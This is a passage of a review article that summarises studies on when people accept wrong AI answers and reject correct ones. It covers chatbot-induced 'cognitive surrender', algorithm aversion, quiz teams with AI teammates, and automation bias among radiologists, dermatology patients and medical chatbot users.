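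In the second study, a time limit did not make people rely more on the chatbot, although it should have if people follow AI to save effort. About half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem, which lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on a problem without the chatbot. Participants with the limit opened the chatbot on 49.9% of problems, against 53.9% for those without it, and followed 72.3% of its wrong answers, against 74.6%. Using the chatbot under time pressure could greatly raise or lower accuracy. Hurried participants who opened it at least twice solved 71.3% of the problems when it was right, far more than unhurried people solved alone, and 12.1% when it was wrong.

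Incentives had a clearer effect. In the third study, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they were right.

| Accuracy in the third study | Without chatbot | With chatbot set to be right | With chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

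Participants who received payment and feedback overrode 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for those who received neither. They also followed slightly more of the correct answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right from wrong answers, not just more sceptical. This suggests that many people could have caught more errors but did not try hard enough. However, payment and feedback were given together, and the feedback also helped participants find out that the chatbot was unreliable.

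There is no sign that the incentives made a wrong chatbot less harmful. Participants did about 12 points worse with a wrong chatbot than alone when they had no incentives, and about 19 points worse when they had them. The increase from 12 to 19 is uncertain because the figures for working alone rest on one problem per person.

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of who followed wrong answers. In the first study, people whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute reasoning test had about a quarter of the odds, and people who enjoy effortful thinking also solved more of the problems that the chatbot got wrong. In the second study, only trust predicted how often people followed the chatbot. But participants rated their trust after the task, so some may have reported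 trusting AI because they had just relied on it.

### Offloading, surrender and a third system of thought

Shaw and Nave distinguish two ways of handing work to a machine. In cognitive offloading, a person delegates a limited task and stays in charge of the reasoning. In cognitive surrender, the person adopts the machine's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave gives the calculator as an example of offloading, since it does the arithmetic while its user decides what to calculate. Pasting a whole problem into a chatbot and copying out the reply, as a student might, is an example of surrender.

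The distinction is useful because the two habits may have different effects. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced how much knowledge students retained when they worked on maths problems. It argues that calculators and spreadsheets saved effort without this loss because they left the reasoning to the student.

It is hard to tell from an answer whether a person has surrendered to a chatbot or offloaded work to it. Shaw and Nave looked at cases in which participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted following it as surrender (73.2%) and overriding it with a correct answer as offloading (19.7%). In the other 7.1%, participants rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the problem wrong. Payment and feedback raised the offloading share to 37.1%, and time pressure lowered it to 6.2%.

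These labels do not match the definitions well. Someone who was convinced after studying the chatbot's explanation counts as having surrendered, and so does someone who had the same wrong answer in mind before opening the chat. Someone who disregarded the chatbot and solved the problem alone counts as having offloaded, although they delegated nothing. The shares measure how often people ended up right or wrong, but are weak evidence of how they reached their answers.

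Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave argue that this division wrongly assumes that all thinking happens inside the head. They add a System 3, the artificial reasoning that people now consult, which they say can assist the other two systems or replace them.

In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) object that "surrender" is just a new name for ordinary deference. A patient defers in the same way when accepting a confident doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning. They expect that a confident human adviser giving the same answers would have produced much the same results. They add that people can only surrender to something outside themselves, so AI cannot be both the authority people surrender to and a system of their own mind.

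Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues defend a rival theory that AI is "System 0", a layer that selects and frames information before a person starts thinking, as when a search engine puts an AI summary above its results. They cite an experiment in which AI amplified people's biases more than other people did, and they take this as evidence of a mechanism other than deference. That interpretation fits poorly with their argument that AI merely intensifies something familiar.

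Settling the question requires comparing AI with human advisers, which Shaw and Nave did not do. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in the last of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. They trusted AI advisers 83% of the time, but also trusted human ones 65% of the time. AI was clearly more persuasive, but the human advisers were other participants, who may simply have argued less well than a language model.

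All of these results can be explained without a third system. A simpler account is that people use intuition and deliberation to decide whether to believe a chatbot, as they do with a doctor, and often decide too quickly. Shaw and Nave reasoned that if participants were merely deferring to a source they thought accurate, feedback on each answer should weaken the effect. It did, although much of the effect remained. Deciding quickly need not be foolish, and Shaw and Nave themselves say that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice.

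### Fluent answers and borrowed confidence

People learn from one another to treat hesitation as a warning. Shaw points out in the Wharton Executive Education article that human experts qualify their advice and sometimes admit they don't know, which prompts the listener to think again. A chatbot answers most questions with few signs of doubt, so a listener who waits for hesitation may never be warned.

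Much of an AI's persuasive effect comes from conversation. Jones and colleagues found that discussing a question with an AI changed people's minds far more often than just being told which answer it recommended. Because the discussions contained both arguments and fluent prose, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fluency. But the arguments were about as persuasive for false answers as for true ones. In the first experiment, GPT-4.5 won participants over on the final question 82% of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

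Participants took on the certainty of the model's responses in these conversations but became no more accurate. On the final question, which they had been unsure about, their average confidence in their answer rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

This borrowed confidence can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments that asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that answered the questions incorrectly almost every time.

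In Study 1a, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult it. The AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b used recorded wrong answers. In that study, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3%.

Study 2 also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 and lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. The AI therefore led people to give wrong answers to some questions that they would have got right without it.

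In Studies 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. Study 3 reminded them of these stakes at every question. Study 4 kept the reminders and displayed the AI's answer automatically, as a search engine might.

| | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
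|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Stakes of ten cents raised the share of correct answers among people with AI by five to seven percentage points. This was partly because they consulted it less, on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3 in Study 3. They still did much worse than people without AI. The participants received no feedback, so the results show the effect of money alone, which was small. Larger stakes might have more effect.

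Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that an available answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The results fit at least as well with another explanation, that people with AI were as willing as anyone to admit ignorance but no longer thought they were ignorant. With these stakes, it pays to answer whenever one is more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 2, people with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering made sense if they took that as their chance of being right. But they were right on only 17% of the questions and wrong on about 81%, and they lost 6.4 cents per question, compared with 1.3 cents for people without AI.

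The paper also argues that because the AI was nearly always wrong, its influence cannot reflect sensible delegation. This does not follow, because participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions to make the AI fail. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three gave wrong answers about which vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they were often right on the other questions. Someone used to such models had reason to expect a good answer. The experiments measure how readily people defer to AI, but they don't show how often it misleads people in ordinary use.

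### Checks that miss the error

People can also accept a wrong answer after trying to check it. In the main experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills supervised an AI coding agent on six short tasks. The researchers made the agent's code correct in two tasks, gave it a defect that failed an automatic check in two others, and gave it a silent defect that passed the check in the last two. The instructions said that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent.

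They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results.

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory automatic check | 6 |
| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not one that would reveal the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a relevant test | 26 |
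| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

General checks included rerunning the example supplied with the task and asking the agent to check its own code. These could easily miss a silent defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero.

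To design such a test, a person has to think about what could be wrong. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the code treated capital and small letters alike, tried it, and found the defect. Another assumed the code was correct because it had passed the test cases and the automatic check. Some had the agent write the tests. This can work if the person understands what the tests cover, but otherwise the agent is checking its own work.

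Participants seldom realized they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A passed check seems to have reassured them about requirements the check didn't test.

Effort also played some part. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked serious work more.

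Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first three tasks. They then saw how their solutions had done, and fixed 18 of 35 in the second half. They were no more likely than before to go beyond the compulsory check, but they recognised far more of the defects. Practice, or a suspicion that the experiment contained traps, may explain some of the improvement, but it still suggests that they had mainly not known what to look for. Their success also depended on the defect, with the share fixed ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

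### Complacency after correct answers

Research on automation has long found that people monitor a system less closely when it works reliably. One user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described examining the AI's work at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job.

Relaxing after good results is partly sensible, because they are evidence that a system is reliable, but it is a mistake when people do so on too little evidence. In the programming experiment, one correct result may have been enough to make people relax. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Participants who had already seen a visible failure did about as well overall as those who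 had not, fixing 40% of silent defects compared with 39%.

People may accept an AI's wrong answers even if it hasn't first given them a run of correct ones. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, an always-correct AI persuaded 80% of the participants who disagreed with it on the first question and 95% by the fourth. An always-wrong AI persuaded 56% at first and 35% by the fourth question, because participants learned after each conversation whether they had been right. In the second experiment, which removed this feedback, the AI's record made no such difference. Overall, the always-wrong AI persuaded people 48% of the time without feedback, and the always-correct one 38%. Most of these people were ready to believe the AI from the start rather than growing complacent through experience, and they had little reason to stop believing it without feedback.

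## Why do people reject correct answers?

People often reject correct AI answers because they give their own opinion too much weight, as they do when other people advise them. They can also lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing mistakes that they would forgive in a person, and they may doubt that it can handle an unusual case. Professionals may also worry about blame, or lack the time to work out why an AI disagrees with them.

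### Giving one's own view too much weight

If two equally skilled people each guess a man's weight from a photograph, both would do best to average their guesses. In experiments, however, people usually move only 30 to 35% of the way towards someone else's estimate, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report in *Algorithm appreciation*. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, which Yaniv and Kleinberger described in 2000. A common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the other person's. They also tend to overrate their own judgement.

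Discounting advice from an equal does little harm. If two people's guesses are each typically off by 10 pounds and their errors are independent, the average of the two is typically off by 7.1 pounds (10 ÷ √2). Someone who moves only 30% of the way toward the other's guess is typically off by 7.6 pounds (10 × √(0.7² + 0.3²)), still much better than the 10 pounds from ignoring the advice.

The loss from discounting advice is far greater when the adviser is much more accurate. In a visual estimation task, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one person, picked at random from 314, and others that it came from an algorithm that used all 314 estimates. Participants moved 24% of the way towards the single person's estimate, where 50% would have been best. They moved only 34% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate, although an average of so many guesses is so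 much better than a single one that they should have adopted it almost completely. In the weight example, the average of 314 independent guesses would be off by about 0.6 pounds, but someone who moved 34% of the way towards it would still be off by 6.6 pounds.

These participants trusted the algorithm more than they trusted a person, but still used it far too little. Someone who thinks highly of a chatbot may also use it too little if they have already made up their mind.

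### Harsher judgement of a machine's errors

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested what happens when people see an algorithm make mistakes. In the first of its five experiments, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted from application data how successful business-school students had been. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first completed 15 practice cases and saw the accuracy of their own forecasts, the model's, or both, while the rest had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on ten new cases.

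Across the experiments, people's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's on this task and almost twice as large on another, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 saw the model do better, and even they were generally less likely to choose it.

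Participants lost more confidence in the model after seeing its errors than they lost in themselves after seeing their own. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people with no practice and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 without practice and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance. Pride cannot fully explain this, because the model also lost support when the alternative was another participant's forecasts.

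Unrealistic expectations may have contributed. In the largest experiment, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed six. They expected to get about 17 right themselves and would have managed about two. People had reason to think less of the model after seeing it perform, but they should have lowered their opinion of their own forecasting at least as much.

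The effect was also smaller than the word "aversion" suggests. Among participants in that experiment who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 55% of those who had seen its forecasts still chose to use it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

People are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its answers, even slightly. For *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had 288 people predict high-school students' results on a maths test, and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, but 76% did when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

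The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In another of these experiments, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust it, compared with 71% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of five and 68% with a limit of two. Accuracy also improved, because more people used the model and the limits stopped them from changing its forecasts much. But when participants ranking states could completely overrule ten of the model's 20 forecasts, they did no better on average than people who could not change any, although 77% chose the model, up from 47%.

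Having a little control therefore makes people more willing to accept a model's answers, but there is no sign that it helps them tell which answers are wrong. It improved results in these experiments because the model was better than the participants. With a worse model, the same control would probably increase overreliance.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments found the opposite of algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues gave people identical advice, labeled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. Participants relied on the advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm.

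| Task | Weight given to "algorithm" | Weight given to "people" |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict a song's place in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whether someone will find a stranger attractive | 0.38 | 0.26 |

When 119 researchers predicted the results of the attraction experiment, they wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice, by 14 percentage points on average.

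The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest, because the experiments tested different questions. Logg and colleagues studied people who had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. They point out that participants in the earlier experiments who had seen no forecasts also preferred the model or were indifferent. Just knowing that a model makes errors may also make people less likely to choose it. When Logg and colleagues let people choose between their own ranking of a state and a model's, 66% chose the model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 47% chose the model on the same task, knowing that it was off by 4.3 ranks on average. This comparison is loose because the figures come from separate experiments.

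People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it would replace. In the experiment where 66% of people chose the model's judgement over their own, 88% of another group chose it over a stranger's. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore just attachment to one's own opinion. Expertise may strengthen that attachment, since national security professionals in another of these experiments gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms.

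Whether people reject a computer's advice also depends on the subject and on who the alternative adviser is. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's, and others in which people who imagined being patients followed a doctor more often than a computer. Neither preference is clearly a mistake, since a friend may know one's taste and a doctor is an expert. In the label experiments, the human advice was said to come from ordinary participants.

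### Does aversion persist with language models?

Experiments with language models show little general aversion to AI advice. In the comparison by Jones and colleagues, participants trusted AI advisers more often than human ones. They became harder to persuade when feedback showed them that an AI was always wrong, but that was reasonable, and arguably they should have resisted its advice more.

*AI, Take the Wheel* describes a quiz competition in which teams could silence an AI teammate for the rest of the game if they lost confidence in it. The competition paired 23 experienced quiz players, in nine teams, with AI systems that different developers had built on language models. In one part of each game, humans and AIs could interrupt a question to answer it, but their team lost points if they were wrong. Given the start of a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one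 AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately silenced the AI.

Eight of the nine teams scored more points by silencing AIs than they would have by leaving them active, according to the researchers' estimates. Of the decisions to silence an AI, 73% came later than the best moment and 18% came earlier. The early ones were further off, by almost ten questions in a game of 20. Some teams therefore gave up on an AI much too soon, but more often they waited too long to silence a poor one.

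Strictly speaking, aversion means rejecting advice from a machine that one would accept from a person. Neither study tested whether people forgive a person more readily than a language model for the same mistake, so Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that they do may still hold for chatbots. But any such tendency does not seem to stop people from using them. People also give their own views too much weight, and this problem is more persistent because it does not depend on disliking machines.

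### Unusual cases and blame

An algorithm that works well on average can seem unsuited to a particular case. When Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare themselves with the model, those who predicted students' success thought they were better at treating students individually and detecting exceptions. Those who ranked states by airline traffic saw little or no such advantage. People may therefore think that formulas miss something about human beings but not about airline traffic. These ratings do not show that the belief made anyone reject the model. The belief is also sometimes correct, since a doctor may know something about a patient that an AI has no access to, but it becomes a problem when people find an exception in almost every case.

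Professionals also have to consider how others will judge them. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study by Shaffer and colleagues, which found that people judge professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person. A doctor who expects this has a reason to ignore a correct prediction, even if following it would be better for the patient. Once a hospital records an AI's warnings, doctors could also feel pressure to follow them, because a doctor who overrides a correct warning may have trouble defending the decision. The study is stronger evidence of how people assign blame than of how often fear of blame changes a diagnosis.

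### Reconciling an AI's answer with one's own

When an AI gives a conclusion without reasons, someone who disagrees has to work out whether they or the AI missed something. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital who used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer and lung cancer and to assess bone age. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgement and came with no explanation, which left the radiologists more uncertain.

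In one department, the radiologists put effort into relating the AI's findings to their own, and regularly used the AI's findings in their final judgements. In the other two, the radiologists did not make this effort and did not consistently use the AI's results in their final decisions. The study explains how busy professionals come to make little use of a tool, but it does not show how many correct answers the radiologists rejected.

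In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when radiologists take an AI's prediction into account. They had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with or without an AI's estimates and with or without the patient's clinical history. They used the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer, since many of the conditions have no definitive test. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

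Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but it did not make their estimates more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their error by 4%. Open distrust is unlikely to be the main reason, since only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. Paying them for accuracy made no significant difference.

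Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes best explained the pattern. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the prediction and their reading as independent although both were based on the same X-ray.

An example with odds shows the effect of underweighting. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a disease at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI then reports a finding that the radiologist could not have seen and that is nine times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. Multiplying the odds by nine gives 9 to 4, or 69%. In the model of underweighting, a radiologist who gives this evidence half its proper weight makes only half the change to the logarithm of the odds. That means multiplying the odds by three, the square root of nine, which gives 3 to 4, or 43%.

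If the radiologist orders further care whenever the disease is more likely than not, they will order it based on the correct calculation but not the underweighted one. Of 100 such patients, 69 have the disease, and the radiologist who underweights misses all of them. With correct weighting, the radiologist would have made 31 mistakes, all of them unnecessary follow-ups.

Double counting causes a different error. Suppose the chance of disease is again 20% before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist notices a shadow that is three times as common in patients with the disease, which raises the odds of disease from 1:4 to 3:4, or 43%. The AI's prediction rests entirely on the same shadow, so the estimate should stay at 43%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence triples the odds again, to 9:4, or 69%. Without the AI, the radiologist would have ordered no further care for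 patients with this shadow and been wrong about 43 in 100. With it, the radiologist orders further care for all of them and is wrong about 57 in 100.

Underweighting alone wastes some of the AI's help, but Agarwal and colleagues prove that it cannot make a radiologist's decisions worse than they would be without the AI, provided the radiologist weighs their own evidence correctly. Double counting can make decisions worse, and the two mistakes don't reliably cancel out. If the radiologist in the second example gives the AI half weight, the estimate is still just over 56%, and the decision is still wrong.

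Double counting may explain why the AI helped in some cases and did harm in others. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a confident prediction that a condition was absent, and got worse when its prediction was uncertain, which is one argument for showing only confident predictions. They also got worse in cases where, without the AI, they had been confident that a condition was absent. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would reduce the harm from underweighting its predictions but increase the harm from double counting. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless training can correct both mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone.

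### When one AI agrees with a wrong answer

In another part of the quiz games in *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams answered on their own, saw answers from two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team correctly answered nitrogen. One AI also answered nitrogen, with 87% confidence, while the other miscalculated and answered carbon, with 93% confidence. The team kept nitrogen as its final answer.

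Siding with the AI that agreed with them was right here, but the same habit could lead teams to reject a correct answer. In 998 cases, a team was wrong at first and at least one AI offered the right answer. Teams missed 3.9% of these chances, or about 39. The paper's percentages allow a rough estimate of where the misses came from.

| Situation after the team's wrong first answer | Chances to correct it | Missed |
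|---|---|---|
| One AI agreed with the team, which was confident | 21 | 17 |
| One AI agreed with the team, which was unsure | 10 | 3 |
| Neither AI agreed with the team, which was confident | 157 | 13 |
| Neither AI agreed with the team, which was unsure | 810 | 6 |

About half of the misses came from 31 cases in which one AI repeated the team's mistake while the other had the right answer. Most misses also occurred when teams were confident. These cases made up only 178 of the 998 but accounted for 30 of the 39 misses. When teams were unsure and no AI agreed with them, they almost always accepted the AI's help.

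Misleading advice did less damage. Teams gave up about 11 of the 666 answers they had right at first, or 1.7%. The rate is low partly because at least one AI agreed with the team in 604 of those cases, so the team had little reason to switch. When neither AI agreed, teams gave up about eight of 62 correct answers, or 13%. The paper's detailed figures show that teams gave up correct answers only when the AIs disagreed with each other, although its text links the higher rate to cases in which both AIs gave the same wrong answer.

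The researchers attribute the teams' failure to take correct advice to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That may be part of the reason, particularly for the confident teams, but agreement between a team and an AI was also good evidence that their shared answer was right. The paper's counts imply at least 183 cases in which the team and one AI were right and the other AI was wrong, compared with 31 in which only the other AI was right. So when one of the two competing answers was correct, it was the team's about six times out of seven.

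Teams also did better than they would have by always siding with the AI that agreed with them. They switched to the right answer in 11 of the 31 cases, and gave up a correct answer that an AI supported only about three times. Many of the 20 misses seem to have come from following a sensible rule, which is to trust an AI that agrees with you. Question writers had deliberately made the questions hard for both people and AI, so a tempting wrong answer could mislead a team and an AI for the same reason. In those cases, their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

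## Does expertise protect against either error?

Experts accept fewer wrong AI answers than novices, but they still accept many. They also reject correct answers, sometimes so often that they would do better to accept every answer. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have tested members of the public, students, general practitioners and specialists.

### Where lay users lose correct information

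In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. They had 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of everyday medical problems, drawn from ten scenarios. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups had to consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted health website.

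When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group, who used their usual sources, chose the right action about as often, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models.

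The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 of every 100 cases. That number fell to about 69 in conversations with participants, and fell again, to at most about 34, in the participants' final answers.

The first loss occurred partly because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, more symptoms came up later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

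The second loss was larger. At least half of the conversations in which a relevant condition came up seem to have ended with an answer that left it out. Some participants may have overlooked the condition rather than rejected it, but participants were also little better than chance at choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list of relevant conditions, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' answers.

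The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between people and models, because a list needed only one relevant condition to count as correct, and longer lists were more likely to contain one. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. Still, when Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, which suggests users could have got much more out of the same chatbots. One participant found a clever way to check the answers without medical knowledge, by holding back some information and later using it to test the model's suggestions.

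The conversations took place between August and October 2024, so the models were old by the time the results appeared. Newer models may give better suggestions, but users still have to describe their symptoms and choose among the answers. You Can Know Things' *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies*, a blog post about a study of OpenAI's newer health chatbot, reports that the chatbot recommended the emergency room in only half of the cases that needed it. It did reasonably well on textbook emergencies such as stroke, but worse on those at an early stage, such as the beginning of an asthma attack. These figures don't show how users would respond to the advice.

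### Lay people and family doctors

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 members of the public judged whether pictures of skin showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Everyone judged 12 pictures with and without help from an AI that was right about ten of them. The AI raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Participants would have scored 83.3% if they had accepted all of its answers, so they must have rejected a fair number of correct ones.

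Participants also accepted the AI's wrong answers. Among those who saw a language model's explanation of the AI's verdict, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy still rose because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If they had followed a worse AI just as readily, their overall accuracy would have fallen if that AI was wrong more than about 39% of the time.

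Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the disease in each picture. The AI raised the share of correct first choices by 21.5 percentage points, from 11.5%, and the paper describes experienced doctors as resilient to its errors. That resilience is less impressive than it sounds, because doctors who are right 11.5% of the time have few correct answers for a bad suggestion to overturn, whereas the lay participants had many.

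A fairer comparison comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that the students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did. Xu attributes this to experts' ability to check an AI's reasoning against what they already know, whereas novices treat the reasoning as part of the evidence. The doctors also resisted wrong advice less when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis.

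### Radiologists with more and less experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

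The first two columns of figures below are the experiment's results. The last two show what overall accuracy would be if 30% or 5% of suggestions were wrong and readers responded to each suggestion as they did in the experiment.

| Radiologists | Accuracy with correct suggestion | Accuracy with wrong suggestion | Overall, 30% wrong | Overall, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% | 76.7% |
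| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% | 80.5% |

Experience barely affected radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was correct, but it helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong. Even so, the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

Without unaided readings for comparison, the experiment cannot show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, since some radiologists might have misjudged those mammograms anyway. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, with 12 errors in 40 cases, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong, the gap between the least and most experienced groups would shrink from 9.6 points to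 3.8.

That calculation may be off, because people might respond differently to rarer errors. Radiologists who hardly ever see a wrong suggestion have less reason to be on guard, so they could follow one more often than the readers in the experiment did. But they might also be more careful with real patients, since no patient's care depended on the readings in the experiment. The results are good evidence that experience helps but isn't enough, though they don't show how many women a screening programme would misdiagnose.

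*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller experiment, did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans with and without AI. Some scans had harmless features that the AI wrongly marked as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Without AI the three groups did about equally well, so experience helped here by making readers more likely to stick to a correct reading. But with so few readers, one unusually suggestible or stubborn person could have changed the result.

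Experience may give less protection when the AI misses something. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from the National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked less closely at these cases, according to AuntMinnie's radiology news report on the study, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. An expert can examine and reject a false mark, but may look elsewhere when the AI leaves a cancer unmarked. The study was small, and its organisers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

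### Doctors trained to use AI

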